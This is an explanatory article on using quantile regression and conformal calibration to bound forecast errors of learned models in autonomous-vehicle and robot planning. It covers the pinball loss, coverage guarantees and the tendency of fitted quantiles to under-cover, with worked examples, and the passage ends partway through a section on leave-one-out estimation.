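# Quantile regression for bounding the prediction error of learned models in safety-critical planning

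## Planning around a forecast that can be wrong

Quantile regression is a statistical method for estimating the value that an uncertain quantity stays below with a chosen probability, given the circumstances. Ordinary regression estimates an average, such as how long the drive to the airport takes on a rainy Friday. Quantile regression can instead estimate the time that 95 per cent of rainy-Friday drives stay under, which is more useful to someone catching a flight. Roboticists use the method for a similar reason. Self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots plan their movements with learned forecasters. These are models, usually neural networks, trained on recorded data to predict where other road users will go or how the machine will respond to its controls. Their forecasts are often good but sometimes badly wrong. An error bound is a number or interval that the forecast error should stay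 within at a stated probability, and the planner uses it to set how much room to leave.

Two cars at a junction are enough to show the problem. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, use a pair like this as their own running example. One car, which the robotics literature calls the ego vehicle, is about to turn left across the oncoming lane. Another car is coming towards it. The ego vehicle's forecaster outputs a point: the place where the centre of the oncoming car will be in one second. The forecast error is the gap between that point and where the car actually is when the second has passed. (The distances below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

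On 3 June 2022 in San Francisco, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left while another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The prediction was reasonable, since a car in a right-turn lane usually turns right, but the other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Shepardson (2022) reported that the crash injured two people and that regulators said the software could "incorrectly predict" an oncoming vehicle's path. The police put most of the fault on the speeding driver. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of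 this kind, so the error would barely have affected a measure of average forecast accuracy.

### From an error bound to a region to avoid

*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) describes how to turn a bound on forecast error into a safety distance for a robot that balances on a ball, and the same method applies to cars at the junction. Suppose each car is modelled as a disc, the two cannot touch while their centres are at least 5 metres apart, and the forecast error stays below 2 metres with probability 95 per cent. The planner then keeps the ego vehicle's planned position at least 7 metres from the forecast point. If the oncoming car ends up within 2 metres of that point, the centres are still at least 7 − 2 = 5 metres apart, so the cars do not touch. This is equivalent to adding 2 metres to the other car's radius when planning.

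If α is the allowed miss rate, here 5 per cent, the chance of a collision at that moment is at most α, provided the ego vehicle is where the plan put it. The chance is usually lower, because a large error does harm only if it points towards the ego vehicle. Five per cent would be far too high for a road vehicle, but the amount of data limits how small α can be. When there are several other agents, *When Environments Shift* (2026) requires the distance to the nearest one to be at least a safety margin. A planner normally checks this at every time step of its horizon, the period the plan covers, and recomputes the plan a moment later.

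If the bound is too small, the planner may steer the vehicle into space that another car occupies, and the two can collide. A bound that is too large can leave the vehicle no room to move. For example, 10-metre margins around three approaching cars can merge and cover the whole junction. In their survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) call this the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops or creeps because nearly every available action counts as risky. The size of the region at the earliest time step matters most because, as Muthali and colleagues point out, a large region right in front of the vehicle blocks all progress, however small the later regions are.

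An oversized bound can also be unsafe. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) warns that the highly evasive paths a robot may take to escape a frozen state are often dangerous, and the Cruise car was hit after braking for a danger that didn't materialise. Tighter bounds reduce freezing but don't eliminate it. The same paper cites arguments that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of every individual if its planner doesn't model how people and robots make room for each other.

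### A constant, a Gaussian or a quantile

The simplest bound is a single worst-case constant that the error should never exceed. In *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020) describe this as a traditional approach in control engineering, but object that it can be too conservative because it is the same at all times and places and ignores how the errors are distributed. At the junction, the constant has to allow for an emergency stop, which after one second leaves a car about 4 metres short of where it would otherwise have been. The ego vehicle must then leave the same 4 metres around a car on an empty straight road, even though that car's position one second ahead is predictable to within half a metre. Engineers can make the bound vary with time and state, but they have to work out how it should vary from knowledge of the system, and a driver's intentions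 are hard to derive that way.

Vu and Nguyen use a milder version. They set a radius for each step of the horizon from recorded forecast errors and accept that a fixed share of errors will exceed it. The radius no longer has to cover the worst case, but an obstacle that is about to swerve still gets the same radius as one that is holding its course.

A forecaster can output a Gaussian, with a best guess and a variance that can differ between situations, and the planner then avoids, say, its central 95 per cent. Shen and colleagues note that predictors built on filters, such as the Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for tracking an object from noisy measurements), often assume Gaussian errors. The bound can be wrong when the errors have a different shape. Suppose that 92 of every 100 oncoming cars at this junction hold their speed and land almost exactly on the forecast point, while the other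 8 brake hard and end up 4 metres short. These errors have a mean of −0.32 metres and a standard deviation of about 1.09 metres, so the central 95 per cent of the matching Gaussian runs from 2.4 metres short of the forecast point to 1.8 metres beyond it. This range excludes every braking car, yet it keeps the planner off 1.8 metres of road that no car in the data reached. It covers 92 per cent of cars instead of 95, and the cars it misses are the ones in the way if the ego vehicle plans to pass behind them.

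Fan and colleagues point out that real error distributions may have several peaks and look nothing like a Gaussian, and that a Gaussian approximation can overestimate or underestimate them. The stated probability is therefore accurate only if the Gaussian fits the errors well.

Quantile regression is attractive because it requires no strong assumptions about the underlying distribution, as *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) notes. If the errors from 100 recorded approaches are sorted from smallest to largest, the 0.95 quantile is roughly the 95th. An interval for signed errors needs two quantiles, one at each end. In the braking example, the 0.025 quantile is 4 metres short and the 0.975 quantile is about zero, so the interval contains both the steady cars and the braking ones.

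The *conditional* quantile is the value that the prediction error stays below with probability τ in a given situation x, described by the other car's speed, lane, brake lights and any other model inputs. Because no situation repeats exactly, this quantile can't be found by sorting the errors from many repeats. Quantile regression instead fits a function of x by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates at different rates. The fitted bound can shrink to half a metre on the open road and grow to four metres when the other car's brake lights come on.

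Quantile regression is the best of the three methods where errors are lopsided and depend on context, as they are at the junction, but it also has weaknesses.

An interval from −4 metres to zero also includes the middle, where almost no car ends up, because a single interval cannot represent two separate groups of outcomes. The fitted function can also reflect only the errors in its data, so if no car braked during the recorded approaches, the bound makes no allowance for braking.

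Quantile regression focuses on the edge of the error distribution, which is mostly what matters for avoiding collisions. Fan and colleagues argue that safety-critical planning is generally concerned only with the tails, meaning the probability that the system leaves the safe set. Once the planner has its 2-metre margin, the constraint is the same whether a typical error is 10 centimetres or 30. A Gaussian fit depends mostly on those typical errors and extrapolates to the rare ones, whereas a quantile model estimates the edge directly. However, a quantile shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. Two forecasters can have the same 0.95 quantile of 2 metres even if one's largest error is 2.1 metres and the other's is 8. Some planners in the survey by Shen and colleagues therefore use Conditional Value-at-Risk, an average of the losses beyond a threshold.

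### What the stated probability refers to

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome lies inside the bound, and the miss rate is the share in which it lies outside. If the oncoming car ends up inside its region in 950 of 1,000 approaches, coverage is 95 per cent. If 900 of the approaches took place on dry days and 100 on rainy nights, the bound might have held in 882 of the dry ones and 68 of the wet ones. *Marginal coverage*, the average over all situations, would still be 95 per cent, but *conditional coverage*, the coverage within one situation, would be 98 per cent on dry days and 68 per cent on rainy nights. The average would therefore understate how often the bound fails on rainy nights.

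Rare situations make the gap worse, because a bound can fail in them every time and barely change its average failure rate. In December 2023, a Waymo driverless car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* lists incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the safety risk. Pickups towed backwards are presumably a tiny fraction of traffic. Letting the bound vary with the situation helps, but *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a bound cannot be guaranteed for each situation separately without further assumptions, such as that only finitely many distinct situations exist.

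To check whether a bound covers what it should, engineers need approaches that were not used in training. Errors on the training examples tend to be too small, because the model was fitted to them. The *calibration set* is a batch of approaches that the engineers set aside and use only to correct the bound.

The correction also holds for a new approach if that approach and the calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new approach's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the recorded errors, from smallest to largest, which is all that calibration requires. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive moments of a single approach generally are not. If the forecast is off by 3 metres now, it will probably still be off by a similar amount a tenth of a second later, so a thousand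 frames from ten approaches provide much less information for calibration than a thousand separate approaches.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to compute the bound and the data the vehicle meets in use. For example, the engineers may have recorded every approach in summer, and braking cars now stop later because the road is icy. Lindemann and colleagues list changed weather, changed traffic and the gap between simulators and reality among the usual causes. The bound does not adjust to the shift, so its 2-metre margins are still labelled "95 per cent" even though the share of cars that stay inside them may be quite different.

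### From forecast to plan

The full method has four steps. A forecaster predicts the other car's position, a quantile model bounds the error of that prediction, a calibration step corrects the bound, and a planner chooses a path that avoids the resulting region. Muthali and colleagues build a system of this kind.

The forecaster can be a black box, and the coverage guarantee holds even if its predictions are inaccurate. Vu and Nguyen note that a better predictor doesn't change the guarantee but shrinks the margin, which makes the plan less conservative. The forecaster must stay the same after calibration, because if engineers retrain it, the recorded errors come from a different model than the one in the car.

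The quantile model's inputs must carry some information about when the forecast will be poor, or the bound cannot vary usefully. Muthali and colleagues use the forecaster's own measures of uncertainty, such as the variance of the most probable predicted action. They stress that calibration has to widen the intervals more when the quantile model is inaccurate. A weak quantile model therefore mostly makes the planner leave more space on the road, but it also lowers coverage in the situations it misjudges.

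Standard conformal prediction calibrates the bound by widening or narrowing it according to the ranked errors on the calibration set. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, but does not require the quantile model to be right. Because data from a moving vehicle arrive in sequence and conditions drift, Muthali and colleagues use a variant that keeps correcting the bound during operation. This variant does not assume exchangeability, and its guarantee applies to the error rate over a long run.

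The plan's safety guarantee depends on all of this and on three further conditions. First, the vehicle has to follow the plan closely, so Vu and Nguyen add a separate margin for tracking error, which also covers the motion between the planner's time steps. Second, the planner needs a bound on position. A bound on the other driver's acceleration and steering, such as the one that Muthali and colleagues learn, must first be converted into the set of places that the car could reach. Third, a path around the region has to exist. When none does, Vu and Nguyen's planner lets the robot enter the enlarged obstacle at a heavy penalty, and the stated probability no longer applies to the plan.

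The other driver can also react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle edges into the junction and the oncoming car brakes in response, the forecast error depends partly on the plan. Calibration drives recorded with a more cautious planner may contain no such errors.

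## How the pinball loss produces a bound that depends on the situation

Engineers fit a quantile model like most other learned models, by choosing a loss and adjusting the model to minimize its average loss on recorded data. Minimizing squared loss, a common choice for forecasting, trains the model to predict the mean, while minimizing the pinball loss, which penalizes bounds that are too low and too high at different rates, trains it to predict a quantile.

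Let e be the size of the forecast error on one approach to the junction, q a proposed bound and τ the quantile level. The pinball loss is

- τ × (e − q) if the error is above the bound,
- (1 − τ) × (q − e) if the error is at or below the bound.

At τ = 0.95, a bound one metre too low gives a loss of 0.95, and a bound one metre too high gives a loss of only 0.05. At τ = 0.5 the two losses are equal, and the median is the bound that minimises the expected loss.

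### Why the minimum is a quantile

Suppose the bound rises by a centimetre. The loss then falls by τ centimetres for every error above the bound and rises by 1 − τ centimetres for every error below it. If F(q) is the probability that the error is at most q, the derivative of the expected loss is

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative is zero where F(q) = τ, so the error stays below the bound with probability τ at that point. The derivative is negative for lower bounds and positive for higher ones, so this point is a minimum. Fan and colleagues use the same calculation to prove that their learned bounds hold at the chosen level.

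To check this by hand, suppose the forecast was off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.9 metres on five approaches, and τ = 0.75.

| Proposed bound (m) | Loss from errors above it | Loss from errors below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.350 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 1.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.050 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 1.275 |
| 0.6 (the mean) | 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 | 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325 | 1.300 |
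| 1.9 | 0 | 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625 | 1.625 |

The best bound is 0.5 metres. No value between two recorded errors gives a lower total loss, because the total loss is a straight line from each error to the next. The bound covers four of the five errors, or 80 per cent, because no bound can cover exactly 75 per cent of five errors.

If the largest error had been 19 metres instead of 1.9, the mean would jump from 0.6 to 4.02 metres, but the best bound would still be 0.5 because the derivative depends on how many errors lie above the bound, not how far above it they are. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) proves that this works even for errors so extreme that they have no finite mean, once the loss at q = 0 is subtracted to keep the expectation finite.

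More than one bound can minimise the loss. At τ = 0.8, every bound from 0.5 to 1.9 metres gives the same minimum total loss of 1.30, although the two ends would give a planner very different margins. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) therefore defines the quantile as a set of values, which can be an interval. A common convention is to take the smallest value in the set.

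### From one number to a function

In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) extended the minimisation problem behind ordinary sample quantiles to linear models. In these models the quantile is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it varies with the situation instead of being a single number.

Suppose the oncoming car's brake lights were off in the five approaches above and on in five more, where the errors were 1.0, 2.2, 3.1, 3.8 and 4.2 metres. At τ = 0.75, the best single bound for all ten is 3.1 metres, which covers every approach with the lights off but only three of the five with them on. A model that has the brake lights as an input can give a bound of 0.5 metres when they are off and 3.8 metres when they are on. Each bound covers four of its five approaches, and the total loss drops from 5.225 to 2.85.

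The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* that the expected loss is the average, across situations, of the expected loss within each one. A function that minimises the expected loss within every situation x therefore minimises the overall expected loss, and that function is the conditional quantile. Steinwart and Christmann add that when the conditional quantile is unique, any other function that reaches the minimum differs from it only in situations with total probability zero.

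The model also has to generalize from one approach to similar ones, and how it does this depends on the type of model.

Muthali and colleagues chose a linear model, the most rigid option, because they can update it quickly during operation and see from its weights which inputs widen the bound. A neural network can represent bounds that vary nonlinearly or change abruptly with the inputs. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses one to predict the maximum distance a vehicle will deviate sideways. The drawback is that large networks tend to cover less than the level they were trained for.

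It takes less computation to add output layers, or heads, to the forecaster itself. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, with a network that takes 64 frames of endoscopic video and predicts where the surgeon's instrument will move over the next eight. They froze the part that summarises the video and trained four new heads with the pinball loss, for the lower and upper quantiles of the movement's angle and length. Freezing leaves the forecast unchanged, but the summary was trained to predict the movement and may have dropped details that would show when the prediction is unreliable.

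In their results, after calibration to a target coverage of 70 per cent, the variable intervals for the angle averaged 103.5 degrees, about 8 per cent narrower than the 111.9 degrees of constant-width intervals. For the length, they averaged 0.24 on a scale relative to the image size, about 23 per cent narrower than the constant-width 0.31. Coverage was similar for both kinds of interval. The evaluation used only four patients, and the coverage for length varied by around ten percentage points between random splits of the data, so the 23 per cent figure is less certain than it looks.

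### What the model should predict

A quantile model can predict quantiles of the outcome, of the signed error, or of the size of the error. Sangalli and colleagues predict quantiles of the outcome. Muthali and colleagues predict quantiles of the signed error (the true value minus the forecast) and add them to the forecast.

In theory these two choices are equivalent, because the forecast is a fixed number once the situation is known, so the quantile of the outcome is the forecast plus the quantile of the signed error. In practice the signed error is often easier to fit with a small model. A model of the outcome has to predict both where the car is going and how uncertain that is, whereas a model of the error can rely on the forecast for where the car is going.

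Predicting only the size of the error, as Fan and colleagues do for the width of their tubes, discards the error's direction. In the earlier example of the braking cars, the 0.95 quantile of the error's size is 4 metres, so the planner must avoid 4 metres on both sides of the forecast point, whereas the signed interval covers only the 4 metres short of it. Size is simpler to use, because a single number gives the radius of the region to avoid.

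Bounding the size of the error requires only an upper quantile, at level τ = 1 − α. An interval requires two quantiles, normally at α/2 and 1 − α/2, which split the allowed misses between its ends. If only one end matters, for example because the ego vehicle will pass behind the other car, the planner can allocate all of α to that end. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre and α = 0.05, this reduces the margin at that end from 1.96 to 1.64 metres.

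*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that when both ends of the interval are fitted together, twice their summed pinball loss equals α times the width of the interval plus twice the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. At α = 0.05, missing by a metre therefore adds 40 times as much to the loss as making the interval a metre wider.

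### Inputs and the forecaster's reported spread

The uncertainty a forecasting model outputs is often the most direct sign of a poor forecast. Muthali and colleagues take this uncertainty from a mixture of Gaussians over the other driver's possible actions, using both the distance between the mixture's peaks and the variance of the most probable Gaussian. They found that errors tended to be larger when that variance was larger. In one example scene, adding the variance and covariance features visibly shrank the regions to avoid at the same coverage, but a single scene can't show how large the gain is in general.

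Their model has the form error ≈ βσ, where σ is the reported spread and β is a weight learned with the pinball loss. With several features, β and σ are lists of numbers, and the model adds up the products. If β = 2.5, a reported spread of 0.2 metres on an open road gives a bound of 0.5 metres, and a spread of 1.5 metres behind a braking car gives a bound of 3.75 metres. This example uses position for illustration, but their model bounds acceleration and steering with the same arithmetic.

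The spread doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If the forecaster's spread is half the true spread in every situation, β comes out twice as large and the bound stays the same. The errors don't have to be Gaussian either. With a single σ, the formula is exact if the error divided by σ has the same distribution in every situation. β is then the τ-quantile of that distribution.

This assumption fails when the forecast is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. If a car in a right-turn lane goes straight, as in the Cruise crash, the error could be large while σ is small, and the formula would then give a small bound. If σ = 0, the bound is zero unless the engineers add a constant to the inputs. No choice of β can fix this, because β scales all the bounds together. Other inputs, such as the car's speed, might help.

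An alternative is to train the forecaster with a loss that makes its Gaussian spread match the actual errors more closely, as *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) describes. Planners that used these forecasters succeeded more often where the match improved substantially, but modest improvements made no noticeable difference. The robots also took somewhat longer routes. A lower average forecast error didn't necessarily lead to better plans in these experiments.

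### When quantiles cross

Because each quantile has its own fitting errors, a lower quantile can end up above a higher one. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so crossing is a problem for linear models only if it happens within the range of real situations. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) gives an example from school test scores, where separately fitted quantiles cross among the highest-scoring pupils because the test has a maximum mark. If the ends of a planner's interval crossed, the interval would be empty and the planner would have no region to avoid.

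The simplest way to fix quantiles that are in the wrong order is to sort them after fitting. Suppose the model predicts 1.0 metres for the 0.025 quantile and 0.6 metres for the 0.975 quantile, and the true error is 0.8 metres. The summed pinball loss is 0.39, and swapping the two values reduces it to 0.01. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting reduces the summed loss whenever it changes the order, whatever the true error is.

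Engineers can also forbid crossing during fitting. Fakoor and colleagues note that such constraints may improve accuracy but take more computation and guarantee the order only at chosen points, usually the training examples. Another method builds the order into the network. In *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026), one output gives the lowest quantile and the others give the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. A final step forces these gaps to be positive, so the quantiles can't cross in any situation.

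Fan and colleagues point out that a network can also take the level τ as an input. A planner could then use a higher level for the next second than for the later parts of its plan, which it will recompute anyway. The predicted quantiles cannot cross if the network's output can only rise as τ rises, but *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) reports that very little forecasting work has used such networks.

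Sorting is probably enough when crossings are rare. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* interprets frequent crossings as a sign that the model has failed to capture how the distribution changes with the inputs. Sorting would hide that failure without correcting it.

### Errors with several dimensions

A position error has two dimensions, and a vehicle's heading adds a third. Quantiles require an ordering of the errors, but points on a plane have no single natural order.

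Bounding each coordinate separately gives a box, which fails if either coordinate falls outside its interval. With 95 per cent coverage for each of two coordinates, joint coverage can be as low as 90 per cent. Sangalli and colleagues measured the effect at a target of 70 per cent, where the angle and length intervals each held in about 69 per cent of cases but both held in only 46 per cent. Halving the allowed miss rate for each interval restored joint coverage to 70 per cent, but it doubled the average angle interval to 213 degrees, more than half of all possible directions.

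The size of the bound also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a car's error is up to 4 metres along its lane and half a metre across it, in either direction. A box aligned with the lane covers 8 square metres. If the lane runs diagonally across the map, a box aligned with north and east must cover about 40 square metres to contain the same errors. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) avoids this by measuring positions along and across the road.

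Engineers can also reduce the error to one number and bound that. A bound on the distance between the forecast and the true position gives a circle. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which covers vehicles with trailers, divides each coordinate's error by a scale for that coordinate and keeps the largest result. A single bound then covers all the coordinates, so the miss rate does not have to be divided among them. Including the heading is important because a small orientation error can greatly enlarge the area the trailer might occupy, even on a nearly straight path.

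Boxes and circles can't represent errors that occur together, such as a car that brakes and drifts to the right at the same time. In *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), a network predicts an ellipsoid whose shape and tilt depend on the robot's state and action. The network learns this shape from a Gaussian likelihood instead of the pinball loss, but the ellipsoid's size is determined from held-out data, so the bound doesn't require Gaussian errors. The ellipsoid is still symmetric about the forecast, so it would have the same problem with the braking cars that a bound on the error's size has.

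Statisticians have also extended quantiles to several dimensions. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) cites work on vector quantiles and on directional quantiles, which set a boundary for each direction in space. The simpler shapes have an advantage in planning because a planner can quickly check whether a path touches them.

### What the derivation requires

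The derivation shows that the exact minimiser of the expected loss is the conditional quantile. Training only approximately minimises the loss, and it uses the average over a finite sample instead of the expected loss, which tends to make the fitted bound too low.

Steinwart and Christmann showed that, under typical conditions, the distance between a nearly optimal bound and the true quantile is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss (the loss above the minimum). Reducing the distance tenfold can therefore require reducing the excess loss a hundredfold. The result assumes that the outcomes stay within a fixed limit and that enough of them fall close to the quantile.

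The second assumption is hard to satisfy for the high quantile levels that safety requires. The derivative F(q) − τ changes slowly where errors are rare, so the loss is nearly flat there and a poor bound has only a slightly higher loss than a good one. For example, an excess loss of 0.005 metres means the bound is off by about 0.1 metres if the probability density near the quantile is 1 per metre, but by about 1 metre if the density is 0.01 per metre, as it might be far out in the tail.

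The model must also be able to represent the true quantile. Bai and colleagues study a case where a linear model can do this. The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise with the same distribution in every situation, so every quantile is linear too. If the noise instead grows with the square of the speed, a bound that is linear in speed will be too low at some speeds and too high at others.

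Such a model still has the right average coverage if it includes an adjustable constant term, because setting the loss's derivative with respect to that term to zero makes marginal coverage equal to τ, though coverage in individual situations may be wrong. The formula βσ has no constant term. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero weights each situation in proportion to σ, so slight over-coverage where the spread is large can offset serious under-coverage where it is small. Average coverage can therefore fall below τ even with unlimited data.

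Finally, the usual theory assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the situations the vehicle will meet. Fan and colleagues state this assumption. Muthali and colleagues fit their model to successive moments of a drive, which do not satisfy it.

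## Why fitted quantiles cover less than they promise

A fitted quantile tends to miss too often even when the model can represent the true quantile and the examples are independent. Bai and colleagues proved this for the linear case described above. If the model has d inputs and n training examples, a bound fitted at a level τ above one half has coverage of about

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n.

With τ = 0.9 and ten examples per input, coverage is about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the bound misses about 14 outcomes in 100 instead of 10. With 90 inputs and 300 examples, the formula gives a miss rate of 22 per cent. Simulations confirm that the miss rate is more than twice the intended 10 per cent.

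The result is the same for almost any smooth noise distribution. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, which Bai and colleagues regard as a technical convenience. The formula is an approximation for when d and n are large and d/n is small. In their simulations with 100 inputs, it was very accurate at τ = 0.8 for almost every d/n up to 0.5, but at τ = 0.9 and 0.95 only for small d/n.

Older theory didn't reveal this bias. If d stays fixed while n grows, coverage converges to τ, so the bias disappears in the limit. The inequality of Steinwart and Christmann limits how far a fitted bound can be from the true quantile, but it doesn't show whether the bound is more likely to be too low or too high.

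The shortfall matters most for strict bounds. If the allowed miss rate is α, the actual miss rate is about α + (1/2 − α) × d/n. With 100 examples per input (n/d = 100), a 90 per cent bound misses 10.4 per cent of outcomes, which hardly matters. But a 99 per cent bound misses about 1.5 per cent, roughly 50 per cent more than it should.

Intervals lose coverage at both ends. The formula for lower quantiles mirrors the one for upper quantiles, and combining the two losses gives an interval coverage of about (1 − α) × (1 − d/n). With 20 examples per input, a nominal 90 per cent interval therefore covers about 85.5 per cent of outcomes, compared with 88 per cent for a one-sided 90 per cent bound.

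Even a small linear model, such as the one Muthali and colleagues use, can have too few independent examples for its number of inputs. Five inputs and a thousand examples give a ratio of only 0.005, but if those examples are successive frames from ten approaches, the effective n is probably much closer to ten.

### How errors in the slopes and the intercept affect coverage

A linear bound has slopes, which determine how it changes with each input, and an intercept, which raises or lowers it everywhere. Errors in the slopes make the bound too high in some situations and too low in others, and these errors don't cancel out.

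Suppose the forecast errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the fitted 0.9 quantile is half a metre too high in half of the situations and half a metre too low in the rest. Coverage is 96.3 per cent where the bound is too high and 78.3 per cent where it is too low, which averages 87.3 per cent rather than 90. Large errors are rarer than moderate ones, so raising the bound by half a metre adds less coverage than lowering it by half a metre removes.

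Bai and colleagues prove that small slope errors lower coverage, however the slopes are estimated. The proof assumes that the intercept is correct, τ is above 3/4, the inputs are symmetric around zero, and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, though its spread may differ between situations. The loss of coverage is at least proportional to the squared slope error, which is typically on the order of d/n.

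Errors in the intercept can raise or lower coverage. The expansions in their proof give the following changes in coverage, in percentage points, for τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1.

| Noise | Slope errors | Intercept error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −3.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Exponentially decaying upper tail | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 |

The totals match because one part of the intercept error exactly offsets the effect of the slopes. The other part lowers coverage by (τ − 1/2) × d/n, whatever the noise distribution is.

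The braking cars at the junction show why the single peak matters. Their errors form a second peak, and the 0.95 quantile of the error's size lies on its rising side, where small errors in the fitted slope increase coverage. In the setting of the main theorem, though, the fitted intercept is low enough to cancel this gain and still leave the usual shortfall.

### Neural networks

A model with many more inputs than examples can fit every training outcome exactly. Its pinball loss is then zero at every quantile level, so τ has no effect on the result. Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard way of training these models, reaches such a solution in their linear setting. If the noise is symmetric, a bound fitted this way at the 95 per cent level covers close to 50 per cent of new outcomes.

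Large neural networks can also fit their training data very closely. Bai and colleagues trained three-layer networks on six public datasets and measured coverage on a held-out fifth of each dataset. The table gives average coverage over eight runs, in per cent, for a target of 90. The narrow network has 64 units per hidden layer and the wide one has 512. The last column gives results for the wide network when only its final layer was trained.

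| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Linear | Narrow network | Wide network | Wide, final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime rates | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
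| Medical spending, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

On the crime data, the wide network missed 37 per cent of outcomes, almost four times the allowed rate. Thousands of extra examples didn't reliably solve the problem, since the network still covered only 73 to 81 per cent of outcomes on the medical data. A moderately higher quantile level didn't solve it either. With a target of 95 per cent, the network covered 74.4 per cent of the crime outcomes.

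Training only the final layer kept coverage within about two points of the target. This supports Sangalli and colleagues' use of a frozen network, though the benefit could be smaller if the frozen layers were already trained on the same examples.

The formula for linear models doesn't predict these results when applied to the number of weights. The wide network's final layer has 512 weights, or 0.32 per training example on the crime data, so the formula would give coverage of about 77 per cent, but the measured coverage was 88 per cent.

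The formula also overstates the undercoverage of linear models on the medical data. Bai and colleagues reduced the number of training examples from panel 20 while keeping all the inputs. Coverage was 88.7 per cent at d/n = 0.1, where the formula gives 86, and 84.8 per cent at d/n = 0.5, where it gives 70. They interpret these results as evidence that the theory may hold broadly on real data. The direction of the bias supports this interpretation, but the bias was much smaller than predicted.

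Coverage was similar when artificial outcomes from a linear model replaced the real ones, so non-linear relationships in the data don't explain the low coverage. One possible explanation is that survey answers overlap so much that a training run of fixed length never fits the fine differences between them. The model would then behave as if it had fewer inputs.

### Asking for a higher level

If the size of the bias is known, engineers can compensate by fitting a higher quantile than the one they want. Let κ stand for d/n and τ′ for the level used in fitting. Setting the predicted coverage equal to the target gives

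τ′ − (τ′ − 1/2) × κ = τ, so τ′ = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ).

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85 / 0.9 ≈ 0.944. Substituting it back gives 0.944 − 0.444 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9, as required.

The adjusted level reaches its maximum of 1 when κ = 2 × (1 − τ). By this approximation, the correction needs more than 5 examples per input for a 90 per cent bound, more than 50 for a 99 per cent bound and more than 500 for a 99.9 per cent bound. It can also make the bound unnecessarily large, as it would have on the medical data, where the real shortfall was smaller than the formula predicts.

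### Estimating the miss rate from a single fit

Estimating the shortfall from the data is safer. Leave-one-out validation removes one training example, refits the model on the others, checks whether the new bound covers the removed example, and repeats this for every example. It uses all the data for both fitting and checking, but with a thousand examples, it requires a thousand fits for each setting the engineers want to try.

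For linear quantile regression, statisticians found a shortcut in 2025 that needs only one fit. Each training example can be thought of as pulling on the bound. An example above the bound pulls it up with strength τ, and an example below pulls it down with strength 1 − τ. A model with d inputs and an intercept usually passes exactly through d + 1 examples, whose pulls take whatever values between these two extremes make the total balance. (In optimization theory, the pulls are called dual variables.)

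If an example pulls the bound upwards, refitting without it would put the bound below that example, so it counts as a miss. An example that pulls downwards would still be covered. The leave-one-out coverage is therefore the share of examples that don't pull upwards.

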